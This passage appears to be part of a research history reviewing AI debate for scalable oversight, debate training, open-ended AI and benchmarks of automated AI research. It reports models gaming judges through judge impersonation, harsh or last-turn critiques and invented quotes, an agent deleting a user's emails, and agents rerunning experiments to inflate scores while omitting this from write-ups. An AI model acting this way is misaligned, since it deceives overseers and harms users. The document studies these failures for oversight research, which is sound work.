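"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" acknowledges that its judges were weaker only because they couldn't see the text that the debaters could read. A future model may reason better than its judge, and there may be no quote that settles the question. Without the tool that checked quotes against the text, a debater could invent a different story. The models had also been through RLHF, which encourages honesty, so the results may not carry over to deceptive models.

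Another difficulty with assigning the answers is that a debater may believe the wrong answer it has to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first recorded which side four models took on 145 moral and other contentious questions. The models won more often when they argued for that side, which gives Irving's assumption some support. But when they could choose a side, they tended to pick the one they expected the judge to like. These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment could not measure whether debate leads judges to the truth.

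### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether the result depended on the hidden text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, they ran debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine tasks, with four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. Judges who could read the article did best.

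On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, which included maths, logic and science questions, the advantage over answering alone mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than without one, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse. More persuasive debaters still tended to raise accuracy, but by less than in Khan's experiment. So much of the original gain probably came from passing the judge evidence it lacked. (Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were also at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates.)

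They also questioned consultancy as a comparison, because a consultant that must argue for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. When the consultant could choose its own answer, overall accuracy was often at least as high as in debate. Judges still caught a strong model's mistakes far more often in debate, though they were somewhat less accurate when that model was right. Catching mistakes matters in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

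In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied these rewards but did not train a model with them. A proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. The judge sees the problem and the solution, then labels the solution right or wrong. In the comparison, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

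Debate produced better labels for three of five pairs of debater and judge models. The gains were 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, and came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more, and five pairs is a small sample. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that the same three pairs also improved in maths.

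Debate's need for a critic who knows more than the judge would explain most of the earlier disagreement. A debater who has read the story always has information that a judge who hasn't read it lacks, while a copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro has little that another copy looking at the same question doesn't. Elasky and colleagues don't claim to have reconciled the studies, whose rules and tasks differ in many ways.

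Longer debates added little in these tests. Elasky and colleagues got nearly all the benefit from a single critique, and Kenton and colleagues found three rounds no better than one. In Irving's theory, debate is powerful because many rounds narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, but none of these experiments required the debaters to do that.

### People compared with model judges

The most direct evidence on human judges in debates without a hidden text comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and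 their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is a real but modest gain. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. It finished about nine points ahead, but its final accuracy was far below the 88% that Khan's judges reached with verified quotes. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%, but letting groups discuss the debate brought no improvement.

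Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The title exaggerates the contrast between people and models. The larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so there were fewer errors to correct. When the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by ten points and GPT-4o by seven. Other models' accuracy hardly changed, so prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

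### Training with debate

Radhakrishnan in 2023 and Arnesen and colleagues in 2024 had trained debaters on QuALITY questions, but they assigned each debater an answer to defend. Two teams in 2026 let the model give its own solution, as in the original debate proposal. Both used maths problems with known answers, but they kept the answers out of the debate rewards and used them only to measure progress. They were mainly concerned about reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task.

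Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one rewarded directly for correct answers. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it would agree that a solution looked correct, then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

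The solver kept improving anyway, perhaps because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, so a correct attempt can still score higher than a wrong one even if the judge usually rejects both. The results come from one training run of each kind, and Wells and colleagues say they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

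Without a critic, the solver soon learned to cheat. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain comes from a handful of runs, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

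The two teams disagree less than it seems. The DeepMind team limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The team now thinks that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. But a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

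When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic began to invent quotes and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level of the ordinary judge. So extra rounds may help more in training than they did in the tests on untrained models, at least when the judge is weak.

In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. This is a weaker aim than that of the 2018 proposal, which was for both debaters to learn to tell the truth. It still requires the two sides to compete, and models that were already misaligned could instead cooperate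 to fool the judge.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* tested debate on 28 programming, logic and formal maths questions, using best-of-N sampling as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain. In DeepMind's preliminary training runs, however, an untrained critic gave no advantage over having none. One possible reason is that best-of-N only chooses among answers a model would already write, while a solver in training can gradually learn a trick that works on every question, as DeepMind's solver did when it learned to impersonate the judge. An untrained critic may therefore face an easier opponent under best-of-N than in training.

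## 2024 to 2026: open-ended self-improvement, tests of agents and the merger into BOLD

In 2022, Rocktäschel, Jiang and Grefenstette argued that every learning system needs exploration. Rocktäschel and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to superhuman AI in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024). They argued that an AI able to do a wide range of tasks better than any human would have to be open-ended, and they thought the ingredients for such a system already existed.

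### A definition based on prediction error

Researchers in artificial life and evolution had used the word "open-ended" for decades without agreeing on a meaning. Hughes and colleagues define it relative to an observer, who watches a system produce one thing after another. They call these things artifacts, and they could be aircraft designs, proofs or successive versions of a game-playing agent. After seeing the first *t* artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number *T*. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E stands for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

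- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stopped learning at any point, something harder to predict would always be on its way.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more of the history the observer has seen, the easier any later artifact is to predict.

Random noise shows why both conditions are needed. If every pixel on a television screen takes one of 256 shades at random, an observer soon learns that all the shades are equally likely. Each frame still contains 8 bits of information per pixel that the observer can't predict (log₂ 256 = 8), but later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the noise isn't novel. If someone keeps switching the set to a new and unrelated random pattern, each switch can surprise the observer, but past patterns don't help predict the next one, so the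 system isn't learnable.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A program that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse would learn nothing from the designs and an alien expert would find nothing new in them. DeepMind's AdA agent learned from a space of 25 billion possible tasks, with a curriculum similar to prioritized level replay. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for that long. They also count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended, since it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could then study, but only within one game.

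Language models trained on a fixed dataset fail the test, because an observer who had fully learned the dataset would find nothing new in their output. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a superhuman system must run experiments and learn from the results, as scientists do. Language models would still be useful in such a system because they can produce sensible variations on an idea and judge which ones people would find interesting, which earlier evolutionary systems did badly. The paper's examples include Rainbow Teaming and Promptbreeder.

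The argument is weaker than the word "essential" suggests. Hughes and colleagues accept that a dataset rich enough to produce superhuman intelligence could exist, and claim only that nobody is likely to collect it efficiently in advance. They also accept that their verdict on language models is less clear if developers keep retraining them on new data. Under their definition, a system that advanced so far that people could no longer learn from its discoveries would stop being open-ended for human observers, although it might be more capable than ever. Open-endedness for humans therefore seems more a desirable property of a superhuman system than a necessary one.

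### Risks, and a reply from safety researchers

Hughes and colleagues argue that people can't supervise discoveries they don't understand, so an open-ended system must be understandable to be useful as well as safe. Such a system is also hard to steer, because it often has no fixed objective to adjust and is unpredictable by design. It might discover something dangerous, or pursue the wrong goal once it can act in the world. Society may adapt too slowly, and parts that are safe alone may cause harm in combination. Hughes and colleagues call solutions to these problems minimum specifications for any open-ended system worth building, and want safety research to proceed alongside other research on open-endedness.

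Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) base a warning on the same definition in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (earlier titled *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*). If later artifacts always become harder to predict, a safety test today can't cover everything the system will produce. They write the estimated risk of a future artifact A as Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ], where h is the harm it does and Mₜ is what the observer has learned by time t. Testers might approve the system because this risk is below some threshold for the next artifacts, but a later artifact could exceed it.

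This explains how a safety certificate can go out of date, but it doesn't show that one will. A system could produce increasingly surprising paintings without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that alignment, the matching of a system's behaviour to human values, will fail.

They list seven areas of concern, including unpredictability, misalignment, the difficulty of reproducing or tracing a result, wasted computing, and a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety in which improving any two must worsen the third. Much of their evidence comes from OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that users can extend with add-on skills. In one case, an agent's working memory filled up, it lost an instruction to ask before acting, and it began deleting its user's emails. This failure is worrying, but the search for novelty played no obvious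 part in it. An audit also found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's fast-growing skill registry, which shows poor security rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

Sheth and colleagues propose, among other measures, limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last and using overseers that evolve with the system. They accept that open-ended methods can improve safety, citing Rainbow Teaming as an example, but say the risks still need study. Their practical disagreement with Hughes and colleagues is fairly small. Sheth and colleagues say in one place that researchers must address the risks before further development, but in answering objections they say they don't want development broadly constrained.

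The summary of Rocktäschel's talk at Imperial College London, *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*, describes his aim as an AI that endlessly improves and expands its capabilities. It lists three lines of work: agents that set their own goals, world models that give those agents endless environments to learn in, and language models that improve themselves. Genie (2024), a Google DeepMind project that Rocktäschel co-authored, belongs to the second line and generates environments that a user or agent can act in.

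### Testing agents on games and on research

At UCL, members of the lab were measuring how well language models worked as agents. Davide Paglieri, a PhD student there, led *BALROG* (2024), which collects six existing game environments. In BabyAI the agent follows simple instructions in a grid of rooms, and in Crafter it gathers materials and tries to survive. TextWorld is a set of text adventures, and Baba Is AI is a set of puzzles in which moving words changes the rules. The other two are MiniHack and NetHack, which the lab had used as a test before.

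The models played with no training on the games and no worked examples in the prompt. BALROG gives partial credit for progress, which it measures in NetHack with a new metric based on data about how the game unfolds. At launch, the leading models did reasonably well on the easier games but were very far from solving NetHack. They did worse when they received images of the game along with the text, which Paglieri's team took as a sign of serious problems in how such models use images to make decisions.

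MLGym (2025) tests agents on machine-learning research rather than on playing games. Deepak Nathani led the project, a collaboration with Meta, and his co-authors included Raileanu and Jakob Foerster. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which uses MLGym to test its own agents, lists 13 tasks. Some are standard exercises, such as predicting house prices, classifying images and training a language model. Others involve a maze, a small Atari-style game, a logic problem, or strategies for games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each task has its own numerical score. *ML-AutoResearch* reports whether the agent beats a supplied baseline and how good its successive submissions are overall.

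An agent can do well on both measures by tuning settings such as the learning rate, without inventing a new method. Such tuning is useful, and researchers spend a lot of time on it. But for AI to keep improving itself, people or AI systems must also supply new ideas once tuning stops helping.

### Recursive's first results

In May 2026, Rocktäschel and Richard Socher launched Recursive Superintelligence, usually called Recursive, to automate the whole process. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $4.65 billion when it had fewer than 30 staff. Google's venture capital arm and the American firm Greycroft led the funding, joined by the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. Recursive aims to build AI that improves itself through open-ended search, beginning with AI research and moving on to other sciences.

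According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Rocktäschel explains the motive with an idea from the novelist Stanisław Lem that knowledge may grow too fast for people to absorb. He hopes to get past this "information barrier" by automating the scientific method. This is in some tension with the 2024 paper's aim that people keep understanding and guiding what such systems discover. Automation could help them do so, for instance by producing explanations, but it could also bring the barrier closer.

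Recursive published its first technical results in June. Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment, with many lines of research running at once. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports new records on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
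| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one graphics processor | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 small programs for graphics processors | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better. On SOL-ExecBench, a score of 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware, and Recursive closed 18% of the remaining gap. The other two improvements are each just under 3%, although the NanoChat solution also reached an earlier standard faster than its best rival, which needed roughly 1.3 times as much training time.

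The NanoChat result is the more impressive of the two, because the previous record came from dozens of people working with hundreds of AI agents. In a second run, the system started from a much cruder model and still did slightly better than that group's best. Recursive acknowledges that the system may not have rediscovered the techniques independently, since its language models may already have learned many of them in training. The best solutions combined many changes, including a richer memory for recent text.

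The 2.2-second gain in the speedrun is small compared with earlier progress. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculates that successive records had together made training 31 times faster. It attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to adapted ideas and 1.6 to invented ones. People had therefore also made most of their progress on this task by reusing ideas, so an automated system that does the same could still be valuable.

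Recursive chose benchmarks that suit automated search, with quick experiments, clear scores and little random variation. The company has been less careful when describing the results to customers and investors. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), Socher says that the system can "outperform years of human optimization". It beat a record that people had spent two years lowering, but only by 2.8%. The announcement also describes experiments on how AI can safely improve itself, but gives no method for keeping it safe.

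The three records also do not amount to recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version of an AI carries out the next round of improvement. The system improved small models and pieces of code, not itself. In *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, an interview apparently with Socher, the speaker likewise says that asking an AI to improve another system is "just improvement", and that nobody has yet achieved the recursive kind.

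### Can agents do the rest of the research?

Two tests from late 2026 covered harder parts of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which the research organisation Epoch AI designed to test whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each. Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper.

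Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. This can make a useless method look good. If the results vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of five runs will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the true mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check all of the work, which reduces the benefit of automating it.

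The models faced other obstacles besides a lack of ideas. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still failed to match its result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation that it didn't acknowledge. But InnovationEval so far contains only one problem, whose target is a published success, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary researcher with the same budget would find something as good.

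The second test covers much more ground. In December 2026, the AI data company Scale released RSI Bench, named after recursive self-improvement. As Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, explain, about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, from choosing training data to making models run more cheaply. An agent gets a working baseline and up to 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and a hidden test then gives its score:

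score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points between the baseline and a perfect result, so it scores 71. Results below the baseline get negative scores. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4. On tasks about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

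Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived, which is probably right, but RSI Bench's score of 29.7 doesn't mean that the agents are 30% of the way there. The benchmark scores them against a theoretical limit, such as perfect accuracy or zero prediction error, which is sometimes impossible to reach. Recursive's record on NanoChat lowered the error from 0.9372 to 0.9109, but measured from the previous best it would score less than 3, because the limit would be zero error. Such limits may partly explain the low scores on pre-training. The 29.7 also isn't comparable with InnovationEval's 15%, which is a share of what people have achieved.

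Comparisons with human experts can be much more favourable to AI. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight fixed research problems, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, although the margin of error ran from 1.15 to 4.37. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun without internet access and found that the best models did far better than the others, but that none produced a fundamentally new method.

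In these results, agents are already very good at fixed problems where a score quickly shows whether an idea worked, especially when another program handles the coding. They are less reliable when they have to find a new method, implement it and report honestly on whether it works. The gap could close soon, as GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost five points higher on RSI Bench than GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a month earlier.

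### BOLD

While Recursive was publishing its first results, DARK was joining a much larger group, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), for which the British government announced funding in June 2026. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* lists the five groups that formed it: DARK and Laura Toni's LASP at UCL, Foerster's FLAIR and Shimon Whiteson's WhiRL at Oxford, and Antoine Cully's AIRL at Imperial College London. Foerster, who had worked with DARK since the early papers on training levels, is the director. Rocktäschel is on the leadership team, so he again combines a university post with a job in industry.

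UKRI, the national research funding agency, has set aside up to £60 million over six years for BOLD and a second lab, SOFAIR, which UCL leads. An equal split would give BOLD up to £30 million, but each lab gets about £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. Recursive's computing contract with Amazon is worth several times BOLD's possible share.

That difference helps explain BOLD's choice of research areas. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* describes three. The first is an alternative to backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network) that might need less computing and memory. The second is AI that learns and makes discoveries with people, and the third is robots that can learn from limited data. BOLD plans to begin with 12 fellows and 18 PhD students and to release its software and trained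 models openly. Its partners include Nvidia and AMD, which have both invested in Recursive.

BOLD's "co-scientists" would help human researchers come up with ideas and test them, whereas Recursive wants to automate the entire process. The two aims may overlap for years, since an agent that assists a researcher could later take over part of the job.

Several of DARK's early members had left before the merger. The lab's staff list gives their first jobs after UCL. Akbir Khan, who led the debate experiments, went to Anthropic. Robert Kirk joined the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, as did Alexandra Souly, a former master's student. Minqi Jiang and Mikayel Samvelyan went to Google DeepMind, and Zhengyao Jiang co-founded the start-up Weco AI.
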